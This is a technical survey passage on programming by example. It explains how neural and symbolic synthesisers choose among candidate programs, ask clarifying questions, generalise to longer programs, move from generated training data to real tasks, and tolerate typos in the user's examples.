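The usual preference for the shortest program often doesn't settle which one to choose, because the candidates are the same length. In Wang and colleagues' task, the wrong program and the right one both join seven pieces. In the name task, "the last run of letters" and "everything after the last space" are one expression each. Such ties may explain why ranking by length did not help RobustFill.

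Because a trained network's ranking depends on its training data, Chen and colleagues tried to improve that data. They ran the trained network on its own training tasks. Where it found a program that passed all the examples, including the held-out ones, they replaced the task's random program with it, then trained again. The new programs were mostly shorter and looked more like human code. On Karel, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 89.3% after one round, and a second round added almost nothing. On C, two rounds raised it only from 55.2% to 56.5%. The gains were larger when the training set was small.

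In the second round on Karel, the network's programs became slightly longer again. The examples sometimes leave out an edge case, and an extra `if` can keep the robot from crashing on the held-out grid. A strict preference for short programs would have removed those conditions.

### Asking for one more example

When ranking is uncertain, a system can ask the user about a row where the remaining programs disagree. Lee and colleagues' system similarly asks a language model. Suppose three programs for extracting the surname fit the rows for Smith, Macklin and Jones, and the column also contains the rows below.

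| Row | Last run of letters | Everything after the last space | Last word before any bracket | Removed at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve P. Green (9) | Green | (9) | Green | 1 of 3 |
| Mary O'Brien | Brien | O'Brien | O'Brien | 1 of 3 |
| Ann O'Hara (2) | Hara | (2) | O'Hara | 2 of 3 |

The last column gives the number of programs that the least helpful of the three answers would eliminate. If the user types "Green" for the first row, that eliminates only the second program. The three programs give different outputs for the third row, so one answer there leaves a single program, and a system should ask about that row first.

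Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, use this worst-case measure for programs that contain neural networks, such as one that crops every person holding a baseball bat out of a set of photos. These programs add a second source of uncertainty, because the networks can make mistakes. If the object detector misses a bat, the right program gives the wrong output on that photo, and an ordinary system would reject it. Their tool, SmartLabel, therefore lets a network return a set of likely labels instead of one, and rejects a program only if no combination of those labels gives the user's output.

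For example, a user wants to count the amounts over 5 in a handwritten list, and the second digit could be a 0 or an 8. The right program outputs 2 or 3, depending on the digit. The user's answer is 2, which matches one of these outputs, so the program remains a candidate. SmartLabel can then ask the user for either another output or the digit, and it picks the question whose worst-case outcome is best.

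On 112 image tasks, SmartLabel found the intended program for 98%, after 4.9 rounds of questions on average. Earlier questioning methods reached at most 65% because they assume the network's labels are correct. Spreadsheet text has no recognition errors, so a spreadsheet system would gain less from this approach.

Questions should still be more useful than random examples when the outputs are text. If every answer halved the candidates, it would take 19 questions to narrow the 304,128 programs left after Wang and colleagues' fourth example to one. But an answer is a whole string, so it can separate many programs at once. Their fifth and sixth examples were both drawn at random, yet the fifth removed no programs and the sixth left only one in every 352. A system that compared the programs' outputs beforehand would have skipped the fifth. This approach works only if the intended program is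 among the candidates, and a graph like FlashFill's covers far more programs than a beam of 100 or a few dozen samples from a language model.

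## Solving tasks that need longer programs than those in training

A network that writes whole programs seldom proposes the right one when it is longer than every program in the training set, so there is often no right candidate for the user's answers to pick out. Researchers disagree about the cause. Perhaps training on short programs does teach a network what each operation does, and a better way of getting programs out of the network should let it chain the same operations into longer ones. Or perhaps the network has learned patterns of whole programs, such as "a program is over by the sixth expression", that don't hold for longer programs. Macfarlane and colleagues lean towards the second, more pessimistic view in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, where they describe a network's knowledge as so entangled in its weights that it is hard to reuse, even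 when a new task only recombines familiar concepts.

### Longer inputs are a separate problem

The name program has four expressions whether the name has ten letters or a thousand, and the interpreter runs it exactly in both cases. Input length hardly matters once a system has found the program. It does matter for a network that produces the output itself, because inputs longer than those in training require more steps than the network has carried out before. For example, the LSTM that learned 20-bit addition never added 100-bit numbers correctly.

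Chen, Liu and Song (2017), in *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples*, found the same gap on a harder problem, parsing, where the input is a program's text and the output is its syntax tree. For `x+y`, the tree has a plus at the top and branches for x and y. They trained five existing kinds of network to produce the trees directly for two small languages, an imperative one with 73 grammar rules and a functional one with 66. After training on a million imperative programs of about 50 tokens, the best network parsed 99.6% of new programs of that length correctly, but all five scored 0% on programs of 500 tokens.

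Their own network scored 100% at every length they tried, up to 5,000 tokens. It had trained on only 100 to 150 programs, which averaged fewer than ten tokens, so the longest tests were about 500 times as long as the training programs. The network does not write the tree. It operates a small machine that builds the tree on a stack of frames, each of which holds a few pieces of unfinished tree. The machine has five instructions:

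- `SHIFT` moves the next token of the input into the top frame.
- `REDUCE` joins pieces in the top frame into a new tree node.
- `CALL` puts a new, empty frame on top of the stack, labelled with a function number.
- `RETURN` removes the top frame and adds its contents to the frame below.
- `FINAL` stops the machine and returns the tree.

Nine instructions are enough to parse `x+y`:

| Instruction | Top frame afterwards |
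|---|---|
| `SHIFT` | x |
| `REDUCE` to a variable | Var(x) |
| `SHIFT` | Var(x), + |
| `CALL` | (empty) |
| `SHIFT` | y |
| `REDUCE` to a variable | Var(y) |
| `RETURN` | Var(x), +, Var(y) |
| `REDUCE` the first and third pieces to a sum | Sum(Var(x), Var(y)) |
| `FINAL` | the finished tree |

At each step, the network receives only the function number of the top stack frame, the labels of the pieces in that frame (at most four), and the next input token, while the stack holds everything else. These inputs can combine in only a limited number of ways, however long the program is, so a small training set can cover the combinations that matter.

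The training data contained programs and their trees but no instruction sequences, so the network had to discover the instructions by trial and error. Even in a toy language with only addition and multiplication, a seven-token program has about 7.5 billion possible instruction sequences of the right length. Chen and colleagues therefore searched first over the types of instruction, which leaves 23,816 sequences, and filled in the details afterwards. For each training program, they typically found three to five sequences that built the right tree. Some of these conflicted with what other programs needed, so they then searched for one sequence per program that a single network could learn for all of them.

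The trees made this search easier than it would be for most outputs, because every node that the machine builds correctly also appears somewhere in the correct tree, so training could reward each `REDUCE` separately. Chen and colleagues gave the network a good deal of help. They modelled the machine on a standard parsing algorithm and wrote training programs that covered every construct of the language, ordered from short to long. Without that ordering, their network also scored 0% on longer inputs.

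A newer system, described in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), applies a similar idea to running programs. Its Transformer trained on records of program runs up to 128 lines long. It made no mistakes on one group of test programs whose runs averaged about 1,200 lines. The Transformer reads fewer than 4,096 tokens at each step, however long the run. In both systems, each step depends on a limited amount of information, so a longer run mostly repeats the kinds of steps seen in training.

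### Predicting the next result before writing the next step

A longer program is harder than a longer input because the system also has to work out what the steps are. *ExeDec* divides this work between two Transformers, which can be called the subgoal network and the writing network. A subgoal is the result that the next subprogram should produce on each example. The system repeats four actions:

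1. The subgoal network reads the inputs and wanted outputs of all the examples and predicts the next subgoal.
2. The writing network receives the inputs and the subgoal as a small task of their own and writes one subprogram for it.
3. The system runs the subprogram on every input.
4. The system updates the task so that it describes only the work still to do.

For the column of names, with two of the rows shown, a successful run looks like this:

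| Step | Predicted subgoal | Subprogram | Still to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Macklin", "Lee" | `GetToken(Alpha, -1)` | ", Doug", ", Frank" |
| 2 | ",", "," | `","` | " Doug", " Frank" |
| 3 | " ", " " | `" "` | "Doug", "Frank" |
| 4 | "Doug", "Frank" | `ToCase(Proper, GetToken(Alpha, 1))` | nothing |

In the list language, a line can transform any earlier result, so the system can't cut a finished piece off the output. It adds each new result to the available variables and leaves the wanted output as it was. For the task that turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], the run is:

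| Step | Predicted subgoal | Subprogram | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [7, −1, 2, −2, −1] | subtract 2 from each number | get [14, 4] from [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] or [7, −1, 2, −2, −1] |
| 2 | [7, 2] | keep the positive numbers | get [14, 4] from either of those or [7, 2] |
| 3 | [14, 4] | double each number | nothing |

The system carries forward the real result of each subprogram and never compares it with the subgoal. A slightly wrong subgoal therefore does no harm if the writing network still produces a sensible line. A single beam search runs through the whole process. It ranks each partial solution by

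score = Σₜ [log p(subgoal t | task t) + log p(subprogram t | inputs t, subgoal t)]

and drops partial solutions that crash or that do the same thing as a higher-ranked one.

PCCoder and other earlier systems also ran each line before choosing the next, but they predicted the next line directly from the current results, without subgoals. Shi and colleagues built a version of their own system that works this way, with one network, to test what the subgoals add.

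### Five tests of recombination

Shi and colleagues trained every system on one set of programs and tested it on programs that differ in a specific way:

- The test programs are longer: seven to ten expressions after training on one to six in the string language, and five lines after training on one to four in the list language.
- The test programs mix two groups of operations that appeared only in separate programs during training.
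- The test programs use the two groups of operations in the opposite order.
- The test programs combine an operation with others, although in training it appeared only in one-step programs.
- The test programs use a known operation in a new way. In the list language, for example, training programs accumulate along a list by subtracting or taking the minimum, and test programs do so by adding, multiplying or taking the maximum.

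Only the length test needs programs of lengths not seen in training. The table gives accuracy on programs like those in training and average accuracy over all five tests, with a beam size of 10. A program had to reproduce all the examples the system received.

| System | Strings, familiar | Strings, five tests | Lists, familiar | Lists, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeDec | 95.5% | 87.0% | 61.2% | 23.1% |
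| ExeDec without subgoals | 94.9% | 80.2% | 64.7% | 18.1% |
| Plain Transformer | 90.9% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 5.7% |
| Latent Programmer | 76.1% | 33.7% | 46.5% | 3.5% |

The plain Transformer did especially badly on longer programs and on the reversed order. Latent Programmer, a system by Hong and colleagues that writes a short plan before the program, did no better. They had expected the plans to help most with long programs, but the plans do not use program execution. The comparison is a little unfair to Latent Programmer, because Shi and colleagues ran out of memory and had to use a smaller network.

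These results fit both sides of the disagreement. The plain Transformer and the step-by-step systems have almost the same design and learned from the same kinds of short program, so the training data contained reusable parts, but the plain Transformer did not reuse them. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' inputs. A decoder that writes the whole program can count the expressions written so far, and no training program continued past the sixth. ExeDec's writing network receives a one-step task, so it has no earlier expressions to count.

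A network can also fail to write longer programs because its training programs never used the variable names that longer ones need. If training programs always named their variables in order, no four-line program would use the names that a fifth line needs. Shi and colleagues avoided this by choosing the names at random during training.

More computation does not seem to help a network that lacks such a structure. When Macfarlane and colleagues added layers to their direct predictors to match the computation of their own system, the predictors got worse on familiar tasks and still could not handle unfamiliar ones. Syntax errors account for few of the failures. When *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested a network on unfamiliar programs, nearly all of its failures were valid programs that computed the wrong thing, and many of these were close to right.

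ExeDec's two networks give it more parameters than the plain Transformer, but this doesn't fully explain its lead. A version with about as many parameters as the Transformer scored only 1.4 points lower on average than the full ExeDec. The lead does depend on search. With a beam size of 1, the plain Transformer beat ExeDec on familiar tasks, by 83.7% to 81.4% on strings and by 50.7% to 39.1% on lists. ExeDec has more chances to go wrong in a single run, and gains more from trying several.

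### Where the version without subgoals did better

On the length test in the list language, the version without subgoals did slightly better than ExeDec. It also did better on list programs like those in training, 64.7% to 61.2%. ExeDec's lead on lists comes from other tests, mainly those with new combinations of operations.

Shi and colleagues suggest that subgoals offer little extra protection against length because longer programs mislead a network that has information about how far along it is, and neither step-by-step version receives that information directly. Subgoals do shield the writing network from irrelevant clues about which operations the rest of the program uses.

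Single-step accuracy supports this. The table shows how often each network's first guess for a step matched the known program when all the earlier steps were correct.

| Network | Strings, familiar | Strings, longer | Lists, familiar | Lists, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal network | 97.7% | 97.2% | 55.8% | 31.6% |
| Writing network, given the true subgoal | 97.1% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 96.4% |
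| Single network without subgoals | 94.9% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 41.9% |

Writing a step for a known result generalizes to longer programs in both the string and list languages. The subgoal network, which chooses the next result, generalizes for strings but not for lists, so it is the weaker part in the list language, and the version without subgoals does not have it. The list figures are too low in absolute terms because only the known program's result counts as correct, and a list task often has several good next steps.

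Small errors also add up over a long program. If a string system kept only its first guess for each expression, and each guess independently had a 94% chance of being right, it would get 65% of seven-expression programs right and 54% of ten-expression ones. A list system with a 42% chance of getting each line right would complete about 1% of five-line programs. Beam search avoids some of these failures by keeping several candidate programs, and some tasks can also be solved by a program that differs from the known one.

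In 2023, Shi and colleagues also tried the approach on PaLM 2, then a leading Google language model. The prompt described a made-up Python library and gave four worked examples, and no test program had more than three steps. In the version with mostly ordinary Python, PaLM 2 solved 25 of 200 familiar list tasks when it wrote the whole program at once, 30 when the system ran each line and showed it the result, and 46 when it also predicted each line's result before writing the line. On the test with longer programs, it solved 1, 4 and 3 of 200, respectively. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-5 has since found much longer programs on PBEBench, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the similar programs in its training data were.

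### Subgoals that the other network can use

When a subgoal is wrong, the writing network works toward the wrong output. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025) argue in *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* that ExeDec has this problem because it uses a subgoal for every step. Their system, TIIPS, first tries to reach the final output without subgoals. If that fails, it starts again with a subgoal for the first step only, then for the first two steps, and so on. On five-line DeepCoder tasks, TIIPS reached 6.3% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for ExeDec. On longer programs in LambdaBeam's language, which adds lambda functions and a conditional, it reached 16.6%, compared with 13.7%. On RobustFill programs of seven to ten expressions, both systems scored 91.4%.

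Without subgoals, the same writing network scored 0% on the longer string programs. This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, whose version without subgoals averaged 80.2% over the five string tests. The difference is probably due to training, since Shi and colleagues trained a network to choose its own next step, whereas the 2025 experiment reused a network that had only learned to reach a given subgoal. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that subgoals are necessary.

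Scores also vary widely between papers. On familiar DeepCoder programs, ExeDec scored 45.2% in the 2025 paper, 61.2% in its own paper and between 66.5% and 73.6% in a 2026 paper by the same group as the 2025 one. The papers generated their own tasks, and not all of them required a program to be right on a held-out example, so only comparisons within a single paper mean much.

The 2026 paper *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* changes how the subgoal network is trained. ExeDec trains it to reproduce the intermediate results of the known program. Zenkner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] as the first result for a task that turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. Three of the five numbers are right, so ordinary training penalises the prediction only slightly. But no single operation produces this list, because the two 1s in the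 input would have to become 0 and −1, so the writing network cannot write a correct step.

Solver-aware training therefore scores a subgoal by how much it helps the writing network. The writing network learns first, and its parameters then stay fixed. For each training step, the subgoal network supplies its most probable subgoal and another drawn at random from its own probabilities. Each subgoal O gets the reward

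R(O) = log p(next line of the known program | inputs, O)

where p is the probability that the writing network assigns to that line. The training signal is the difference

A = R(drawn subgoal) − R(most probable subgoal).

If the writing network gives the right line a probability of 0.6 after the drawn subgoal and 0.3 after the most probable one, A = ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 ≈ 0.69. Training raises the probability of the drawn subgoal when A is positive, as it is here, and lowers it when A is negative. The subgoal network also keeps learning from the known program's intermediate results. When Zenkner and colleagues left that part out, the network came to predict meaningless subgoals and the system solved fewer than 20% of test tasks.

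The next table compares this with ordinary training on the known results, using the same writing network and search. The last column gives the accuracy when the system receives the known program's true subgoals instead of predicting them. A program had to be right on a held-out example as well as the given ones, and the "longer" programs are the same lengths as in Shi and colleagues' test.

| Programs | Ordinary training | Solver-aware training | True subgoals supplied |
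|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, familiar lengths | 66.5% | 73.6% | 94.7% |
| DeepCoder, longer | 33.3% | 40.7% | 79.8% |
| LambdaBeam, familiar lengths | 58.5% | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| LambdaBeam, longer | 28.5% | 32.5% | 51.3% |
| RobustFill, familiar lengths | 94.1% | 94.1% | not reported |
| RobustFill, longer | 90.8% | 90.8% | not reported |

Solver-aware training helped on both list languages, and on DeepCoder its relative gain was about twice as large on longer programs. Accuracy was still lower on longer programs, falling from 73.6% to 40.7% on DeepCoder. Supplying the true subgoals would remove about two thirds of the failures on longer DeepCoder programs, so most of those failures come from choosing poor intermediate results. On longer LambdaBeam programs, almost half the tasks fail even with the true subgoals. The writing network is therefore also a serious obstacle there, probably because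 it has to build functions that are built into DeepCoder's language.

True subgoals are not always the best ones for a particular writing network. On familiar DeepCoder programs, solver-aware subgoals matched the true ones only 31.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for subgoals from ordinary training. But they led the writing network to the right line more often, 87.2% of the time compared with 73.0%. The system also solved about 63 of 2,000 DeepCoder tasks and about 110 of 2,000 LambdaBeam tasks that it failed when given the true subgoals. Fewer than 2% of these solutions were the same as the known program.

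One of these solutions is shorter than the known program, which has five lines, four of them subtractions. The system's four-line program multiplies one list by half of the other, flips the signs and takes the larger of two values at each position. Zenkner and colleagues' filter for tasks with shorter solutions evidently missed at least one, so the 40.7% may include some tasks that did not need a longer program.

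Zenkner and colleagues also tested the system on list puzzles that people had designed to study how humans learn rules. They kept the 129 distinct puzzles for which a search found a solution in LambdaBeam's language. Without further training, the solver-aware system solved 42.3% of them and the ordinary one 33.0%. The results varied considerably between training runs, and the selection favours tasks that suit the language. Still, the test is a useful check that the improvement is not specific to one task generator.

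They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on DeepCoder tasks. Before fine-tuning, it solved 5 of 200 tasks when it wrote whole programs and 15 when it worked step by step. After fine-tuning, it solved 56. A further 250 steps of ordinary training raised this to 61, while 250 steps of solver-aware training instead raised it to 69. The solver-aware version solved 13 tasks that the ordinary one did not, and the ordinary one solved 5 that the solver-aware version did not. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the experiment used a single training run. It does not test whether the model can write longer programs than those in its training, because the program lengths in Llama's original training data cannot be controlled.

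### Why string programs extend and list programs do not

RobustFill drops much less than DeepCoder (from 94.1% to 90.8%, compared with 73.6% to 40.7%), even though its string programs grow by up to four expressions and DeepCoder's list programs grow by only one line. This is because the two languages combine their steps differently.

A RobustFill program joins its pieces from left to right, so each correct step leaves a visible remainder of the output. For example, the exported software list that RobustFill failed on has the output "Excel-Meetings-OneNote-Word", which needs seven expressions. After the first expression produces "Excel", the remainder "-Meetings-OneNote-Word" needs six, a length that ExeDec's networks were trained on. The input is longer than the 20 characters in their training data, but the same reasoning applies to shorter strings. The first step is also not much harder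 than it would be in a shorter program, because the network only has to find an expression that produces the beginning of the output, which no later expression can change.

In a list program, every later line can change what an earlier line produced, so the network receives evidence of the first line only after all the others have run. For example, both numbers in the output [14, 4] are even, which hints at a final doubling, but almost nothing in the output suggests that the program subtracted 2 first. Adding another line at the end would hide the subtraction further.

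A list task can also be solved by doing the steps in a different order. After subtracting 2, the system could double the numbers, which gives [14, −2, 4, −4, −2], and then keep the positive ones. For every input, this gives the same output as filtering before doubling. But if the known program filters first, ordinary training treats the doubled list as a mistake.

A wrong step also has different consequences in the two languages. In the string language, the search can drop a piece as soon as it fails to match the expected output, as DP-Beam does. In the list language, a useless line still produces a valid list. The line uses up one of the allowed steps and stays among the variables, where it can worsen the networks' predictions at every later step.

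A system can use the part of the output still to be produced only if it computes that part. The plain Transformer was trained on the same string language but failed on most longer programs because it was not shown what its first six expressions had already produced. DP-Beam removes bad candidates but does not give the decoder a shorter task, so it does not help in the same way.

The advantage is also specific to string concatenation. PBEBench's tasks edit strings too, but they behave like list programs because each replacement works on the result of the previous one.

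## Moving from generated training tasks to real ones

Most results on longer programs come from generated tasks rather than spreadsheet users' tasks, and researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Devlin and colleagues argue that random training tasks are good enough because the network learns "function semantics", or what each function does.

Critics suspect that the network also learns patterns specific to the generator, such as the usual size of the inputs it produces and which functions it often combines. Such a network would do well on new tasks from the same generator and badly on tasks from a slightly different one. Testing on tasks from the same generator cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the critics changed the generator.

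### Same programs, different inputs

Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, ran this test on Karel, the robot language. They rebuilt Bunel and colleagues' sequence decoder, which solved 73.5% of the usual generated test tasks. They then drew new grids for the same test programs, varying evenly in size, in the share of cells with walls or markers, and in the number of markers per marked cell. Running each program on its five example grids also had to cover every branch without a crash. On these tasks, accuracy fell to 27.9%.

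The number of markers per cell made the most difference. The table shows accuracy on grids where a quarter of the cells contain walls and 65% contain markers.

| Markers in each marked cell | Trained on the original grids | Trained on evenly varied grids |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one or two | 21.1% | 63.3% |
| One to nine, equally often | 3.0% | 63.7% |
| Mostly eight or nine | 0.1% | 62.8% |

Picking up a marker works the same way on a pile of nine as on a pile of two, so the change should have had little effect on a network that had learned what the functions do. The same network design solved about 63% of the tasks after training on the varied grids, so the tasks were not impossible.

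Accuracy fell similarly when the programs changed. The original network scored 0.64% on tasks whose programs all had nested `while` loops, since its training data contained few such programs. More surprisingly, it also did poorly on some very simple programs. It solved 99% of the programs without loops or conditions in the usual test set, but when Shin and colleagues listed such programs systematically, it solved 16% of those with one action and 73% of those with eight. The original generator had kept only programs with at least two actions, including at least one move, so the training data had no programs that only turned the robot left.

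### Balancing the training data

Shin and colleagues' remedy is to choose some features of the tasks, such as program length or depth of nesting, and make every value of each feature about equally common. The generator still proposes tasks at random, but it keeps a task whose feature has the value x with probability

g = (p_min + ε) / (p(x) + ε)

where p(x) is how often the generator produces that value, p_min is the frequency of the rarest value, and ε is a small constant. Suppose 80% of the proposed programs have no nesting and 20% have some. With ε = 0, the generator keeps every nested program and a quarter of the others, which gives equal numbers. With ε = 0.025, it keeps 27% of the others, and the mixture is about 52 to 48. The constant matters when a value is very rare, because without it the generator would throw away nearly everything it made.

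They also tried balancing one feature of the training data at a time for a network that predicts the last digit of the answer to a sum such as 5+4*(2+3) without writing a program. They trained it separately on expressions from two common generators and tested it on a mixture of four. It scored 83.8% and 78.3%, and balancing raised these scores by an average of 2.8 and 5.0 points. The gains are much smaller than on Karel, probably because the expressions are simpler and the generators less skewed.

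Adding 20,000 loop-free programs of each length from 1 to 20 to balance the training data lowered Karel accuracy on the usual test set from 73.5% to 71.8%. It also barely helped with the shortest programs. Shin and colleagues tested the five possible one-action programs with ten sets of grids each, and the model solved ten of these 50 tasks (20%), up from eight (16%).

The most relevant test used 36 Karel exercises that people had written for students. The network trained on the original grids solved 4, and the one trained on varied grids solved 7. Both had trained with five examples per task, but these exercises have fewer, often only one. When Shin and colleagues varied the number of examples in training, the scores rose to 12 and 11, respectively. The varied grids no longer helped, and Shin and colleagues point out that the grids in the exercises resembled those from the original generator.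 Spreading the training data evenly helps with real tasks only if they differ from the old training data in the features the researcher chose to balance.

Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, try to avoid choosing the features by hand. They start with PCCoder, the network that searches for list programs line by line, and look for ranges of numbers and list lengths on which it does badly. They keep the ranges where it does worst, alter them slightly, test again, and add tasks from the worst of all to the training set. After 20 rounds, these made up 160,000 of 300,000 tasks. The resulting network did better than three alternatives, including Shin and colleagues' balancing, on lists of small positive numbers like the ones people use when they write examples by hand. However, Suh and Timen's version of that balancing was weak. It made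 the data only about 11% closer to an even spread, because many list programs accept only certain inputs.

RobustFill's 92% on spreadsheet tasks is direct evidence that training on randomly generated tasks can carry over to real strings, and Devlin and colleagues found that networks that did better on generated tasks generally did better on real ones too. Two differences from Karel may explain this result. The string language has no loops or conditions, so there are no rarely used branches that an unbalanced generator could miss. RobustFill also ran up to a thousand candidate programs on the examples, whereas the Karel figures count only the network's first program. RobustFill's own first program fitted the examples only about half the time, so the search probably makes up for much that the network has not learned.

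### Measuring how unfamiliar a task is

Shin and colleagues could show that the test tasks differed from the training tasks, but not by how much. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen made this difference measurable by using a language small enough to list every program. Each program applies up to six operations to a single number x. The operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The language has no constants, but a program can make 0 as x − x and 1 as exp(x − x). After removing programs without enough valid outputs, the researchers had about 7 million left.

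They measured the distance between two programs in two ways:

- **Behaviour.** They run each program on a fixed set of inputs between −10 and 10, rescale the outputs so that only the shape of the curve counts, and compress the result to 32 numbers. Two programs are close if their curves have similar shapes.
- **Structure.** They cut each program's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces, count the pieces, and compress the counts to 32 numbers. Two programs are close if their trees contain similar pieces, whatever they compute.

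Each task gives the network 1,000 input-output pairs, far more than any spreadsheet user would provide, so ambiguity is not much of a problem. Voigt and colleagues trained Transformers on three different sets of a million programs. One set covered the range of program behaviours evenly, and another covered the range of program structures evenly. The third, called the diverse set, was sampled evenly across distinct functions but kept differently written versions of each. The table shows how often the first program a network generated was right on all 1,000 pairs.

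| Training set | Diverse test | Test spread over behaviour | Test spread over structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Spread over structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The network trained for behaviour has the best score in the table, but that score falls by about two thirds on the other test sets. Diverse training gives about 19% on every test set. As in the Karel results, a high score on data like the training data is a poor guide to the score on a different data set.

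In these tests, the training and test programs came from the same overall range. Voigt and colleagues then trained networks only on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of the range and tested them on the outer 20%. When they measured distance from the centre by behaviour, accuracy was 13.1% on both new inner programs and outer ones. When they measured it by structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% on new inner programs to 13.0% on outer ones. Their abstract gives this drop of about six percentage points as a relative loss of "over 30%".

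These results give some support to both sides of the disagreement. The networks could produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar arrangements of functions, as Devlin and colleagues would expect of a network that has learned what functions do. They had more difficulty with unfamiliar arrangements, which is consistent with the trouble that plain Transformers have with longer programs. Invalid syntax accounted for only about 20 to 26 failures per 1,000 tasks.

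Larger networks did better, but the gains were log-linear, meaning that accuracy followed a curve of the form

accuracy = a + b · log(computation).

Every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points. If it added five, going from 20% to 40% would take 10,000 times as much computation. Neither larger networks nor allowing more attempts closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures.

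Voigt and colleagues call this a fundamental bottleneck, but their experiments cannot establish that. Their networks had two to eight layers, and the trend across them may not continue to models thousands of times larger. The networks also had to write the program with no intermediate reasoning, whereas current language models reason at length before answering. First-try accuracy also understates what a complete system could do. A system could write ten programs and run them all on the 1,000 examples, which would almost always identify a correct one if there was one. The diverse network wrote at least one correct program in ten tries on 47% of the diverse test tasks.

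Their main experiment may also overstate how well the networks do, because it keeps different programs that compute the same function, so a test function can appear in the training set in another form. In a stricter version with one program per function, no network got more than 2.4% right on the first try. They conclude that the networks had relied on the alternative forms, but the stricter training set was also ten times smaller, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

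Fine-tuned language models seem to follow the same pattern. According to *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025), Li and Ellis found that fine-tuning helps as long as the training and test tasks overlap.

### Typos in the examples

Generated examples are also cleaner than real ones, because a program computes every output exactly, while people make typing mistakes. Devlin and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by inserting, deleting or replacing random characters in the observed examples of their 205 spreadsheet tasks, leaving the held-out examples clean.

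When the examples contain no typos, FlashFill and the best version of RobustFill both score 92%. With typos, FlashFill scores 6% and RobustFill 80%. One or two wrong characters are enough to make FlashFill fail on most tasks, while RobustFill loses about two points per wrong character. RobustFill's 80% comes from ordinary beam search with a beam size of 100, which scored 83% without typos, so typos lowered its score by 3 points rather than 12.

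FlashFill fails when an example contains a typo because it looks for expressions that reproduce the outputs exactly. If the user types "Smith, Jhn" for "john Smith", no rule for first names gives "Jhn" in that row and "Doug" in the next.

Two changes made RobustFill tolerant of typos. First, Devlin and colleagues added random typos to the training examples but still trained the network to write the original program, which did not lower accuracy on clean examples. Second, the system returns the candidate program whose outputs are closest to the user's, even if they don't match exactly. It measures closeness by character edit rate, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to its length.

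The name task in its original form, with "Smith, Jhn" and "LEe, Frank", shows why the second change is necessary. The right program outputs "Smith, John" and "Lee, Frank", each one character away from the user's version, and matches the other two rows. That is 2 edits over 45 characters, or 4.4%. The rival program, which takes everything after the last space, is also one edit away for Smith, but it turns "Frank Lee (123)" into "(123), Frank", which is five edits away. Its total is 6 edits, or 13.3%, so the right program ranks first although neither fits all the examples. A candidate that does fit every row has an edit rate of zero and still comes first.

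### Symbolic methods that tolerate noise

A hand-written search can also work without exact matching. *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data* (Handa and Rinard, 2020) replaces the requirement that a program fit every example with a loss function, which measures how far the program's outputs are from the user's. The system builds a graph that groups all programs up to a size limit by their outputs on the user's inputs. Programs in the same group have the same loss, so the system needs only the smallest program from each group. It returns the one with the lowest loss, or the smallest if there is a tie.

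The choice of loss function matters a great deal. The table applies four of them to the name task with its two typos.

| Loss function | Last run of letters (right) | Everything after the last space (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite unless every row matches | ∞ | ∞ |
| Number of rows that differ | 2 | 2 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 6 |
| 1 per missing character, infinite for any other error | ∞ | ∞ |

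The two programs tie when scored by rows because both miss the same two, so only edit distance distinguishes them. The last function accepts "Jhn" but not "LEe" because the second typo changes a letter instead of dropping one.

Handa and Rinard designed that last function for a test in which they deleted one character from every output. With it, their system found a program that matched the original clean outputs on all 16 string tasks, even though every output it received was wrong. With edit distance, it managed this on 8 of the 16, and the others needed two or three correct outputs. The test favours the method, since the researchers knew what kind of error to expect and did not check the programs on new inputs.

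Bayes' rule shows what a good loss function should be. If q(O | P(I)) is the probability that a user who means P(I) types O, then the most probable program is the one that minimises

−log p⁰(P) − Σᵢ log q(Oᵢ | P(Iᵢ)),

where p⁰(P) is the prior probability of the program. The best loss for an example is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability of that typo. If users never make mistakes, this becomes the usual rule that a program must fit every example. Handa and Rinard (2021), in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, work out loss functions for cases where the errors are fully or only partly known, and give conditions under which more noisy examples make the right program more likely to win. RobustFill gets a rough version of this from its training, where typos occur at random, but a real user's typos may follow another pattern.

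Some errors come from a network that processes the input rather than from the user. In *PLANS* (Dang-Nhu, 2020), a network converts videos of an agent into descriptions of what it does, and a symbolic solver then writes a program that explains the descriptions. In one game environment, more than 99% of the tasks had at least one mistake among their 25 descriptions. The solver discards the descriptions with the lowest confidence scores, a few at a time, until a program fits the rest. Barnaby and colleagues instead ask the user about uncertain readings. Neither method carries over directly to a typed spreadsheet cell, which has no confidence score.

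### One wrong example in the wrong place

A single mistake can do much more harm than a random typo if it supports a different program. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, studied this with a symbolic synthesiser that returns the program with the fewest mismatched rows. On 141 real-world string tasks, random typos made the result worse in 7 of 705 trials. When they searched for the most damaging replacement of one output, they found one that made the result worse for 8 of the 141 tasks.

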